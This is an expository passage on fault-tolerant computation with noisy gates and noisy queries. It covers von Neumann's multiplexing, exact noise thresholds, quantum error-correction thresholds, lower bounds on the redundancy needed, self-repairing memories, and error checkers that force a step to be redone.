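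### Multiplexing

His second construction, multiplexing, avoids both the tripling and the limit set by the last gate. It carries each signal on a bundle of *N* wires throughout. The bundle represents a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and a 0 if at most 7% are on, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. No single gate determines the result, but whoever uses the result must be able to tell a mostly-on bundle from a mostly-off one.

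Von Neumann analysed the scheme for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Combinations of NAND gates can compute any logical function. The scheme replaces each NAND gate in the original design with three layers of *N* gates each.

The first layer, the executive stage, does the computing. Its *i*th gate takes the *i*th wire from each of the two input bundles. This stage can roughly double the share of wrong wires. If both bundles should be fully on but 7% of the wires in each are off, even gates that work perfectly give the wrong output on 1 − 0.93² = 13.5% of the wires, because one wrong input makes a gate's output wrong.

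The next two layers form the restoring stage. Each splits every incoming wire in two, shuffles the wires, and feeds them in pairs to *N* NAND gates. If a share α of the incoming wires is on, a layer in which no gate fails turns on a share 1 − α² of its outputs. One layer therefore inverts the signal, and two layers turn α into 2α² − α⁴. This moves any share below 61.8% towards 0 and any share above it towards 1.

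If gates fail 0.5% of the time and 93% of the wires in each of two input bundles are on, the executive stage, which should turn every wire off, leaves 13.9% on. The first restoring layer inverts this to 97.6%, and the second brings it to 5.2%, safely below the 7% level. If gates fail 1.07% of the time, the same calculation ends at 7.0%, which leaves no margin. Von Neumann therefore found a limit of ε = 0.0107 for the gate failure rate in this design. At or above it, the chance of a malfunction stays above some positive value however many wires each bundle has.

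The shuffling is necessary because the two branches of a split wire always carry the same value, so a gate that received both would get no extra information from the second. Shuffling pairs each wire with an unrelated one, so that the formula for α holds. In a network with feedback, a fixed pairing could also return an error to the gate it came from, and the error would persist. Von Neumann stated precisely what the permutation must achieve but didn't prove that a suitable one exists. He thought that most complicated permutations would work, and suggested a candidate based on rotating the binary digits of each wire's number.

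### How large the bundles must be

At ε = 0.5%, the average outcome in the worst case is 5.2%, so a malfunction requires a random deviation of nearly two percentage points. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, and the probability of one this large falls almost exponentially with *N*. Von Neumann estimated the probability that a multiplexed gate malfunctions as the upper tail of a normal distribution beyond 0.062√*N* standard deviations.

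His table contains numerical errors. In an edition of the lectures from 2010, the editor, Michael Godfrey, printed recalculated values beside the originals:

| Wires per bundle *N* | Malfunction probability, original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^−2 | 2.98 × 10^−2 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 3.08 × 10^−3 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^−4 | 3.68 × 10^−4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^−6 | 6.10 × 10^−6 |
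| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 2.90 × 10^−10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^−19 | 9.20 × 10^−19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 5.52 × 10^−23 |

The recalculated column uses a standard approximation to the tail, which is slightly too high for small bundles. At *N* = 1,000 the exact tail is 2.5 × 10^−2, a little below the original figure. The original values are too low for large bundles, by a factor of almost two at 10,000 wires and more than four at 25,000.

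These corrections hardly change the designs. For the computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, the recalculated formula gives about 14,200 wires per bundle instead of 14,000. Von Neumann noted that 25% more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

His second example was the human nervous system. He assumed 10^13 basic units, each acting ten times a second, and allowed one serious error every 10,000 years. This requires a bundle size of about 28,000, twice what the computer needs, because *N* grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. These figures all assume that failures are independent, which he himself doubted.

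### Exact thresholds for formulas, bounds for circuits

The figures 0.73% and 1.07% each apply to only one design. Finding the true noise threshold means showing that some design works at every error rate below it and that no design works above it. Researchers have done this mainly for formulas, which are networks where each gate's output feeds only one later gate. In a general circuit, a gate's output may feed several others.

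The definition of reliable computation here is weak. There must be some fixed δ below one half such that, for every logical function, some network of noisy gates computes it with an output error of at most δ on every input. An error of 49% would satisfy this definition, as long as the error didn't get closer to one half for larger functions.

Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, was the first to prove that some error rates below one half are too high for any formula. Tomás Feder soon extended the result to circuits. In 1991, Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact threshold for formulas with three-input gates. It is 1/6, the point at which von Neumann's map stops restoring. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*,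 generalised this to gates with any odd number of inputs *k*:

β_*k* = ½ − 2^(*k*−2)/(*k* · C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2)),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The derivation is the same as for three inputs. Near one half, a perfect vote among *k* multiplies the signal by *k* · C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2)/2^(*k*−1), and the threshold is the noise level that cancels this gain.

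Two-input gates were harder, because two votes can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%, for formulas made only of NAND gates. To prove that reliable computation is possible below this threshold, they used the same pair of NAND layers that von Neumann used for restoration. His scheme used one round of restoration per computing step and tolerated much less noise. Evans and Pippenger's impossibility proof assumed that the inputs were noisy too. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, removed that assumption and proved the same limit for all 16 types of two-input gate.

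| Network | Inputs per gate | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 2 | Threshold exactly 8.856% | Evans and Pippenger; Unger |
| Formulas | 3 | Threshold exactly 16.7% | Hajek and Weller |
| Formulas | Odd *k* | Threshold exactly β_*k*: 23.3% for 5 inputs, 27.1% for 7 | Evans and Schulman |
| Formulas | Any *k* | Impossible from ½ − 1/(2*k*): 25% for 2 inputs, 33.3% for 3 | Pippenger |
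| Circuits | 2 | Possible below 1.07% with multiplexed NAND gates | von Neumann |
| Circuits | 3 | Possible below 0.73% with triplicated majority gates | von Neumann |
| Circuits | Any *k* | Impossible from ½ − 1/(2*k*) | Feder |
| Circuits | Any *k* | Impossible from ½ − 1/(2√*k*): 14.6% for 2 inputs, 21.1% for 3 | Evans and Schulman, in earlier work |

Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits can tolerate any noise level that formulas can. Impossibility results for formulas don't automatically apply to circuits, because a circuit might tolerate more noise by reusing a gate's output.

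### Why too much noise makes every design fail

The impossibility proofs extend the argument about the memory cell, whose signal shrank by a factor of 1 − 2ε in each cycle. A circuit can send the same bit along many paths, so a proof has to show that the paths together can't make up for the signal lost along each one.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through the version by Evans and Schulman that gives the circuit bound. It measures the signal in bits of information. Choose one input *x*, let it be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and fix the other inputs so that the correct output still depends on *x*. If the circuit errs with probability at most δ, its output must contain at least

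1 − *h*(δ) bits about *x*, where *h*(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

Each gate computes a value, then flips it with probability ε. This random flipping preserves at most a fraction *c* = (1 − 2ε)² of the value's information about *x*. A path through *m* gates therefore contributes at most *c*^*m* bits, and the output's information about *x* is at most the sum of these amounts over all paths from *x* to the output.

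Tracing the paths backwards from the output gives a bound on the sum for all inputs. The output has a weight of 1, and each gate divides its weight equally among its inputs. A path through *m* gates with *k* inputs each then has a weight of 1/*k*^*m*, and the weights of all the paths add up to at most 1. If *c* is at most 1/*k*, the amounts *c*^*m* also add up to at most 1. The bounds for a function's *n* inputs then total at most one bit, so the output contains at most 1/*n* bits of information about at least one of those inputs.

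So whenever *k*(1 − 2ε)² ≤ 1, or equivalently ε ≥ ½ − 1/(2√*k*), the output error δ must satisfy 1 − *h*(δ) ≤ 1/*n*. Being right 60% of the time requires about 0.029 bits, which is more than 1/*n* when *n* is at least 35. At or above this noise level, then, no circuit of any size can compute a function of 35 or more inputs with 60% reliability.

The argument works for any type of gate, but it overestimates how much information gets through. A gate passes on the full fraction *c* only when the signal is weak and the value has a particular distribution. Summing over the paths also counts overlapping information more than once.

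Evans and Schulman, following Hajek and Weller, prove the exact results for formulas by tracking the chance of an error on each wire when *x* = 0 and when *x* = 1. They show that at or above the threshold β_*k*, no noisy gate with *k* inputs can do better than a noisy majority gate at keeping these probabilities away from the point where the wire's value no longer depends on *x*. Repeated majority voting fails at that noise level, so every sufficiently deep formula fails too. A formula for a function with many inputs must be deep, because a tree of *k*-input gates with few layers can't have many inputs. The proof requires a gate's inputs to be independent once *x* is fixed. They are independent in a formula, where they come from separate branches, but may not be in a circuit.

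With two-input gates, even this comparison fails, because a single gate can strengthen a signal even when its failure rate is above the threshold. In Unger's example, an OR gate fails 10% of the time. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the chance of being 0 differs by 10 percentage points for each input and by 12.8 points for the output. The gain is temporary, because it moves the wire's average value to a level at which the following gates weaken the signal more. Unger therefore multiplied the difference by a factor that depends on the wire's average value. He proved that this weighted difference never grows when the failure rate is at or above the threshold, and that it shrinks steadily as long as the signal is stronger than any chosen minimum.

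### What remains open

These results don't give the exact threshold for circuits. It lies between 8.9% and 14.6% with two-input gates, and between 16.7% and 21.1% with three-input gates. Unger conjectured that circuits with two-input gates have the same threshold as formulas. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, knew of no set of gates for which the two thresholds differ, but this doesn't prove that they never do. Unger expected his method to work for formulas whose gates have four, six or more inputs, but did not carry it out.

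The thresholds also depend on which gates are noisy and what values they can produce. Shutty and colleagues studied two-input formulas in which only the AND gates fail, while the XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ, never do. The threshold is then exactly 1/6, almost twice the threshold when all two-input gates are equally noisy.

In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024) instead let each wire carry one of three values and reserved the third as an error signal. When a gate fails, the two wrong values are equally likely. Their two-input gates can compute any ordinary two-valued function for every ε below 1/6. Gates that can signal an error can therefore tolerate more noise than gates that can output only 0 or 1.

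### When better gates make things worse

Most of these positive results assume that every gate fails with probability exactly ε. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, showed that for formulas with two-input gates, a design that works under this assumption can stop working if some gates fail less often. There is a rate α₂, lower than 8.856%, at which reliable computation is possible if every gate fails with probability exactly α₂, but almost all functions become impossible to compute reliably if an adversary may choose each gate's error rate anywhere from 0 to α₂.

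A tree of NAND gates illustrates how better gates can do harm. Suppose every gate fails 8.8% of the time, just below the threshold. After many layers, a wire is on with probability 65% if the stored bit has one value and 56% if it has the other. Restoration keeps these probabilities on opposite sides of the dividing point, 61%.

If every second layer, starting with the next one, consists of perfect gates, the dividing point moves to 71%. Both probabilities are below it, so both drift to about 11%, and the wire no longer carries any information about the bit. This happens because the design relied on where the noise had put the dividing point, and removing some of the noise moved it.

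Voting among three inputs avoids this weakness because a majority gate treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, so its dividing point is always one half. If each input is right more often than wrong, a more reliable gate always gives a more reliable output. Von Neumann's guarantee for triplicated majority gates therefore also holds when each gate's error rate is at most 0.73%. With two-input gates, a designer who knows only an upper limit on the error rates may be worse off than one who knows that every gate is equally bad.

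### The quantum threshold

Engineers building quantum computers aim to bring error rates below the noise threshold. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, two-level physical systems that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits are much more error-prone than modern transistors. Because quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied, a quantum code spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits instead of using simple repetition. Measurements on groups of physical qubits reveal where errors have occurred without revealing the stored state.

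According to the quantum threshold theorem, which dates from the late 1990s, a device made of faulty components can perform any quantum computation with arbitrarily high fidelity (*Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Adversarial Errors*, 2026). In the version given in *Quantum Computers* (2009), the error rate in every computer cycle must stay below a threshold greater than zero. An adversary may choose the particular error in each cycle within the allowed range of noise, so the components don't all have to be equally bad.

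Impossibility results put upper bounds on the threshold, as they do for ordinary circuits. They often assume depolarising noise, which replaces a qubit's state with a completely random one with probability *p*. *New Limits on Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2006) rules out fault tolerance when *p* reaches about 45% for certain one-qubit gates, even if a standard set of other gates is perfect.

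Kempe, Regev and colleagues (2008) proved a quantum counterpart of signal decay in *Upper Bounds on the Noise Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computing*. In their model, gates act on *k* qubits with noise of strength *p* on every input, and one-qubit gates can be almost perfect. If *p* is greater than 1 minus a quantity of order 1/√*k*, the output of a deep enough circuit hardly depends on its input. Total randomness corresponds to *p* = 1 here and to ε = ½ for ordinary gates, so the bound has the same form as the classical one for circuits.

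An experiment can test whether a device is below the threshold by making the code larger. Above the threshold, the added qubits introduce more errors than they help correct, so the logical error rate rises; below it, the rate falls. Google Quantum AI reported a falling rate in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The surface code arranges qubits in a square grid, and its distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information undetected. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5, and then from 5 to 7, reduced the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.14 each time. The distance-7 code used 101 physical qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. It preserved its state 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit did.

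If the factor of 2.14 held for larger codes, an error rate of one in a million per cycle would require distance 27, or about 1,460 physical qubits for one logical qubit. The experiment tested only storage, and computing with logical qubits adds operations that can fail.

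## How much redundancy a computation needs

Below the noise threshold, the redundancy a computation needs depends on its size. Any circuit of *L* perfect gates can be replaced by a reliable circuit of on the order of *L* log *L* noisy gates. Von Neumann reached this figure through multiplexing, which carries each signal on a bundle of wires. His argument was heuristic, as Pippenger recounts in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986). R. L. Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov proved the result rigorously in 1977.

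By the union bound, a computation with *L* multiplexed gates fails with probability at most δ if each of them malfunctions with probability at most δ/*L*. The malfunction probability falls almost exponentially as the bundles grow, so on the order of log(*L*/δ) wires per bundle are enough. With basic gates that fail 0.5% of the time and δ = 5%, von Neumann's formula gives about 7,400 wires per bundle for a million multiplexed gates and 14,400 for a trillion.

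Pippenger (1989) proved in *Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates* that changing the set of gates, their error rate or the permitted output error multiplies the necessary network size and depth by at most a constant. This holds for a suitable model of failure, as long as reliable computation remains possible.

### Why parity needs the logarithm

A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The sensitivity of the function is the largest such number over all inputs. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the *n* input bits are 1, has sensitivity *n* at every input. OR, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1, has sensitivity *n* when all bits are 0, 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 when two or more bits are 1.

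Dobrushin and Ortyukov also stated in 1977 that computing a function with sensitivity σ requires at least on the order of σ log σ noisy gates. The parity of *n* bits has sensitivity *n*, so it would require at least on the order of *n* log *n* noisy gates, whereas *n* − 1 XOR gates are enough without noise. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) contains the first correct published proof, which covers only parity.

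The proof begins by moving some of the noise from the gates to the wires, an idea from Dobrushin and Ortyukov. If each gate has at most *k* inputs and each wire flips its signal with probability γ = ε/*k*, the chance that at least one of a gate's input wires flips is at most ε. The gate's own failure probability can therefore be set so that, counting both causes, its output is wrong with probability exactly ε. The new circuit then has the same output error as the old one.

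Let *m*_*i* be the number of wires that carry input bit *x*_*i* into the circuit. Since a gate has at most *k* inputs, the circuit has at least (*m*_1 + … + *m*_*n*)/*k* gates. The remaining step is to show that the average of the *m*_*i*, *m̄*, must grow with log *n*.

If the input bits are fair coin flips, no circuit can do better than an observer who sees every noisy copy of every bit and reasons perfectly. The observer's best guess for *x*_*i* is the majority value of its *m*_*i* copies. The probability that all *m*_*i* copies are wrong is γ^(*m*_*i*), so the guess is wrong with at least that probability.

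The best guess for the parity is the parity of these guesses, which is wrong when an odd number of them are wrong. If guess *i* is wrong with probability *q*_*i*, the same algebra as for von Neumann's memory cell gives

1 − 2P(parity wrong) = (1 − 2*q*_1)(1 − 2*q*_2)…(1 − 2*q*_*n*).

Each *q*_*i* is at least γ^(*m*_*i*), and 1 − *a* is never more than e^(−*a*). For a given total number of wires, the sum of the γ^(*m*_*i*) is smallest when all inputs have equally many. An output error of at most δ therefore requires

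1 − 2δ ≤ e^(−2*n*γ^*m̄*),

and solving for *m̄* gives

*m̄* ≥ (ln(2*n*) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2δ))) / ln(*k*/ε).

The number of wires each input bit needs therefore grows with log *n*, and the whole circuit needs on the order of *n* log *n* gates.

The bound settles the rate of growth but is a poor guide to the actual number of gates needed. For the parity of a million bits, with two-input gates, ε = 0.5% and δ = 5%, it requires at least 2.8 wires per input and hence 1.4 million gates, only 40% more than without noise. Multiplexing the same computation with NAND gates, four to each XOR, would take about 100 billion gates, about 70,000 times as many as the bound requires.

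### The faulty proof and its repair

Pippenger and colleagues found two faults in the 1977 proof. One was in a lemma about independent misreadings of the inputs. Its proof relied on the inference that if the probability of exactly one misreading is small, misreadings must be rare and the wires therefore numerous. But that probability is also small when misreadings are very common. If each of 1,000 possible misreadings has a 10% chance, about 100 usually occur, and the probability of exactly one is 2 × 10^−44.

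The other fault was an inference about conditional probabilities. Dobrushin and Ortyukov seemed to assume that an outcome that is likely given each of two events must also be likely given that exactly one of them happens. This fails for two events that nearly always occur together, because the outcome "both happen" is likely given either event but impossible given that exactly one happens.

The parity formula avoids both problems because it accounts for every odd number of misreadings, but it works only for parity. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved the theorem for every function. Rüdiger Reischuk and Bernd Schmeltz proved it independently.

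Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* gives the general argument. It starts with an input *z* for which flipping any one of σ bits changes the answer. Flipping one of these bits while some of its wires fail sends the same signals into the circuit as leaving the bit alone while exactly its other wires fail. The circuit is right on the flipped input with probability at least 1 − δ, so there is some pattern of failures on that bit's wires under which it is right at least that often. Under the opposite pattern, the circuit is wrong on *z* just as often.

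Each of the σ bits has such a harmful pattern, which occurs with probability at least γ^*m* if the bit has *m* wires. Gál considers the probability that at least one of these patterns occurs, whereas the faulty proof considered the probability that exactly one does. If at least one occurs, the circuit is wrong on *z* with probability at least (1 − √δ)². A reliable circuit must therefore make it unlikely that any harmful pattern occurs, which requires on the order of log σ wires per bit.

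A circuit of noisy gates needs a redundancy factor of order log *n* to compute any non-constant function that depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. Parity and OR are both functions of this kind.

The bound concerns raw inputs. *Bounds on Reliable Boolean Function Computation with Noisy Gates* (Wang, 2011) illustrates this limitation with four bits stored in a seven-digit code like Hamming's. A single flipped digit never turns one valid codeword into another, so a function of the seven digits can have sensitivity zero, and the theorem then requires no redundancy. The logarithmic factor is thus proven necessary for reading unprotected data, and it does not multiply again at each later layer. However, encoding the data is itself a computation that must be done first.

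### Why most functions need only a constant factor

Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for almost all Boolean functions, the noisy circuit need only be a constant factor larger than the perfect one. This seems to conflict with the lower bound, since a typical function is highly sensitive.

The two results are compatible because a typical function needs an enormous circuit even without noise. Almost every function of *n* bits takes about 2^*n*/*n* gates, because there are far more functions than smaller circuits. Sensitivity can't exceed *n*, so the lower bound is at most of order *n* log *n*. For *n* = 30, 2^*n*/*n* is about 36 million and *n* log₂ *n* is about 150, so reading the inputs repeatedly adds little to the total.

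Gál reports a sharper result by Dietmar Uhlig. As ε approaches zero, the number of noisy gates sufficient to compute any function of *n* bits comes arbitrarily close to the number that almost all such functions need without noise. The redundancy factor for a typical function therefore approaches 1.

The functions people usually want to compute have circuits small enough to build, whereas a typical function of 100 bits would need about 10^28 gates. Pippenger showed that constant-factor redundancy is also enough for many specific functions, but parity needs a logarithmic factor even though its circuit is small. For functions whose perfect circuits are much larger than *n* log *n*, the sensitivity bound can't be used to prove that any redundancy is necessary.

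### The cost in time

A circuit's depth, the number of gates in succession from input to output, determines how long the computation takes. Redundant copies can run in parallel, so making a circuit reliable increases its depth much less than its size. Multiplexing replaces each layer of gates with three layers, however wide the bundles are.

In his 1986 paper, Pippenger studied the depth of formulas built from minority gates, which output the opposite of the majority of their three inputs. Like von Neumann's triplicated design, his scheme alternates computing layers with correcting layers. At ε = 1.6%, one correcting layer per computing layer is enough. A computing layer may reduce the probability that a wire is right from 95.6% to 90%, and the correcting layer then restores it to 95.6%. If the perfect formula has depth *D*, the reliable one has depth at most 2*D* + 1.

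More reliable gates need less frequent correction. When errors are rare, a computing layer at most roughly doubles the error probability, while a correcting layer roughly squares it. At an error rate ε, about ½ log₂(1/ε) computing layers can therefore run before a correction is needed. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about ten layers, so correction adds only about 10% to the circuit's depth.

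Pippenger also proved that, with three-input gates, some functions need at least 1/(1 + log₃(1 − 2ε)) times their original depth. At ε = 1.6%, this bound is a 3% increase in depth, while his construction increases depth by 100%. These figures measure only depth. A formula can also be very large, because each gate's output can be used only once.

### Memory that repairs itself

Storing *K* bits in separate bundles takes on the order of *K* log *K* components. In 1968, Michael Taylor reduced this to order *K*, a result that Gács (1986) describes in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. Taylor used low-density parity-check codes, in which each parity check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. The circuit that corrects one bit therefore stays the same size however many bits the memory holds.

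Taylor's memory preserves its contents for a number of steps that grows as a power of its size. A. V. Kuznetsov, using an idea of Mark Pinsker, extended this to a number that grows exponentially with size. Gács notes that information stored during a computation decays and needs active maintenance. Both designs therefore have to keep correcting errors for as long as the data must last.

These memories, like von Neumann's circuits, need intricate wiring. Large designs of this kind don't fit in three-dimensional space if the wires have a fixed length, and longer wires are more likely to fail. Gács therefore studied cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its near neighbours.

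The obvious design for a row of cells is to have each cell take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This corrects a single wrong cell but not two wrong cells side by side, because together they form a majority in each other's vote. Noise keeps creating such groups of wrong cells, and Gács expected the row to lose its contents after about 1/ε² steps.

In two dimensions, a rule by Andrei Toom solves the problem. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. The cell at the north-east corner of a square island of errors has two correct neighbours, so it changes to the right value. The cells to its west and south then have two correct neighbours as well, and they change in the next step. If no new errors occur, a 10-by-10 island disappears in 19 steps.

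A computer can use this rule by keeping many copies of each cell of a one-dimensional automaton in a two-dimensional slice and correcting the copies within the slice. The number of copies grows slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the computation's size, which is the number of cells times the number of steps. The computation takes no more steps than it would without the copies.

Gács proved that a one-dimensional cellular automaton can store a bit indefinitely even if every cell is noisy, which many researchers had believed impossible. The construction is a hierarchy in which a block of cells simulates one cell of the same automaton, a block of such blocks simulates a cell at the next level, and so on. Higher levels repair damage too large for the lower ones. The hierarchy exists only in the states of the cells, where errors can damage it too, so the rule must also rebuild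 the hierarchy. The redundancy in space and the slowdown are both powers of the logarithm of the computation's size.

### When only the queries are noisy

All these overheads arise when the gates are noisy. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) considered a reliable controller that can get its data only through noisy queries. The controller can ask for an input bit or a comparison of two numbers, and each answer is independently wrong with probability ε. It can repeat a query, choose the next one based on earlier answers, and process the answers without error. A reliable program that consults unreliable people or language models is an example.

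Repeating each query and taking a majority vote turns a method with *T* queries into a reliable one with of order *T* log(*T*/δ). Feige and colleagues found that some tasks require this extra logarithm and others don't. The table gives orders of magnitude, leaving out constant factors:

| Task | Queries with perfect answers | Queries with noisy answers | Growing extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of *n* bits | *n* | *n* log(1/δ) | None |
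| Parity of *n* bits | *n* | *n* log(*n*/δ) | log *n* |
| Whether at least *k* of *n* bits are 1, *k* ≤ *n*/2 | *n* | *n* log(*k*/δ) | log *k* |
| Largest of *n* numbers | *n* | *n* log(1/δ) | None |
| Median of *n* numbers | *n* | *n* log(*n*/δ) | log *n* |
| Finding a place in a sorted list of *n* | log *n* | log(*n*/δ) | None |
| Sorting *n* numbers | *n* log *n* | *n* log(*n*/δ) | None |
| Merging sorted lists, *n* numbers in all | *n* | *n* log(*n*/δ) | log *n* |

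### How some tasks escape the logarithm

OR needs fewer queries than parity because the controller can treat the two possible answers differently. With a million bits and ε = 1%, the controller queries each bit until zeros lead by one or ones lead by four. If zeros lead, it moves on to the next bit. If ones lead, it stops and reports that the OR is 1.

If all the bits are 0, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 100 million per bit, or 1% in total. If exactly one bit is 1, the controller has about a 1% chance of missing it. The first answer settles most bits, so the whole procedure takes at most about 1.02 million queries on average. For parity, misreading a single bit, whether 0 or 1, makes the result wrong. Keeping the total error near 1% requires a lead of four answers for either value, and about 4.08 million queries.

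The controller saves queries by querying a bit many times only if it looks like 1. A circuit cannot adapt in this way because its wiring is fixed, which is why OR needs on the order of *n* log *n* noisy gates but only on the order of *n* noisy queries.

Feige and colleagues compare finding the largest of *n* numbers to a sports tournament with *n* teams. Each pair plays one game in the first round, best of three in the second, best of five in the third, and so on. Early rounds have many pairs but few games per pair, so the total stays below 3*n* games. With 1,024 teams it is 3,049, if every pair plays all its games. The best team has to win ten rounds, but its chance of losing shrinks quickly from one round to the next. If the better team wins each game 99% of the time, the best team has only about a 1.03% chance of losing the tournament, even with far more teams. If all 1,023 pairings played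 the same number of games, and the chances of error were added up over all of them, a similar guarantee would require five games per pairing, or 5,115 in total.

Sorting also avoids an extra logarithmic factor, but for a different reason. The controller can insert the numbers one at a time into a sorted list, finding each place with a search that backtracks when later answers contradict earlier ones. This search needs of order log(*n*/δ) queries to reduce its error probability to δ/*n*. Sorting already takes about log *n* comparisons per number without noise, so the extra queries add only a constant factor. Merging normally takes only about one comparison per number, and a single misplaced number makes the result wrong, so noise adds more than a constant factor there.

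Noise at a fixed rate can help the controller. If it queries the same bit twice and gets two different answers, the two orders are equally likely, so the pair works as a fair coin flip. For some problems, a method that makes random choices needs far fewer queries than any method that doesn't. Feige and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if an adversary may make some answers more reliable.

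### The exact number of queries

The 1994 bounds left the constant factors open. They also described the dependence on ε and δ less precisely than the dependence on *n*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, narrowed the second gap for OR, maximum, searching and sorting. Later work determined the constant for OR, and *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) extended the result to the question of whether at least *k* bits are 1, for *k* much smaller than *n*. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, completed it for every *k* up to half of *n*. As δ becomes small, the necessary and sufficient number of queries on average approaches

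*n* ln(*k*/δ) / ((1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

The denominator is the average evidence from one query, measured as the change in the log odds of a bit. The evidence needed per bit is ln(*k*/δ). With a million bits and ε = δ = 1%, the formula gives 1.02 million queries for OR, 1.5 million for *k* = 10 and 3.9 million for a majority. The corresponding constant for finding the *k*th largest of *n* numbers was still unknown in 2025.

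### A general test for the extra logarithm

A reliable controller can adapt its queries, so a function's maximum sensitivity doesn't determine how many queries it needs. OR has maximum sensitivity *n* but needs only order *n* noisy queries, without an extra logarithmic factor. Its average sensitivity over all inputs is only 2*n*/2^*n*, because nearly every input contains many ones. Gu and colleagues conjectured that a function with average sensitivity *I* needs at least order *I* log *I* noisy queries, and proved this when *I* is proportional to *n*. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) proves it for every function.

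Average sensitivity can still understate the difficulty of a function whose hard inputs are rare. For majority vote, it is only about 0.8√*n*, because a random input is usually far from a tie. The 2026 paper therefore also gives a test based on a chosen set of inputs. If each input in the set differs in one bit from at least *d* others in the set that have the opposite answer, the function needs on the order of *d* log *d* queries.

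For majority with odd *n*, the set can consist of the inputs one vote short of a majority of ones and those that just reach it. Each input then has (*n* + 1)/2 neighbours in the set with the opposite answer, so majority needs on the order of *n* log *n* queries. For OR, no set gives every input more than one such neighbour. The all-zero input has *n* neighbours with the opposite answer, but it is the only neighbour of each of those with the opposite answer.

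Similar questions can therefore require different numbers of queries. Suppose each query checks whether two points in a network of *n* points are directly linked. Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether the whole network is connected takes on the order of *n*² log *n* noisy queries, the same order as checking every possible link log *n* times. Deciding whether the network contains a triangle takes only on the order of *n*² log(1/δ) queries.

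## Checking and redoing steps

Majority voting uses extra steps on every result, including the many that are right the first time. A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result. If it can tell right results from wrong ones, only the steps whose results it rejects need to be redone. The computation reruns each rejected step from the same starting point and moves on once the checker accepts the result.

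### The error that remains after a check

A checker can err in two ways. Its false-acceptance rate *a* is the probability that it accepts a wrong result, and its false-rejection rate *b* is the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose that each attempt at a step is wrong with probability ε, independently of earlier attempts, and that *a* and *b* stay the same from one attempt to the next. An attempt then produces a right result that passes with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *b*), and a wrong result that passes with probability ε*a*. The chance that the checker accepts is the sum of the two,

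*A* = ε*a* + (1 − ε)(1 − *b*),

and the error left after acceptance is

P(wrong, given acceptance) = ε*a*/(ε*a* + (1 − ε)(1 − *b*)).

The first attempt always takes place, and the process starts over with probability 1 − *A*. The expected number of attempts *N* therefore satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *A*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*A*.

Suppose a step fails with probability ε = 10%, and the checker accepts a wrong result with probability *a* = 20% and rejects a right one with probability *b* = 5%. The checker then accepts 87.5% of attempts, so an accepted result takes 1.14 attempts on average, and 2.3% of accepted results are wrong. If two independent checkers of this quality must both accept, a wrong result passes with probability 4% and a right one with probability 90.25%. The share of accepted results that are wrong falls to 0.5%, and the average number of attempts rises to 1.23.

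Aksu states the same result in terms of odds. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by (1 − *b*)/*a*, here 4.75. The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 43 to 1 after one acceptance and 203 to 1 after two. The number of independent checks needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required odds.

False acceptances matter much more than false rejections, which mainly lead to extra attempts. In the example, halving *a* cuts the remaining error to 1.2%, while eliminating false rejections only cuts it to 2.2%.

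A checker can also help when a step is usually wrong. Suppose 90% of attempts fail, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong results (*a*) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*b*). Then 8.7% of accepted results are wrong, and it takes 9.6 attempts on average to get one accepted. A vote would work here only if the wrong answers varied enough that the right one was the most common.

### When voting is cheaper

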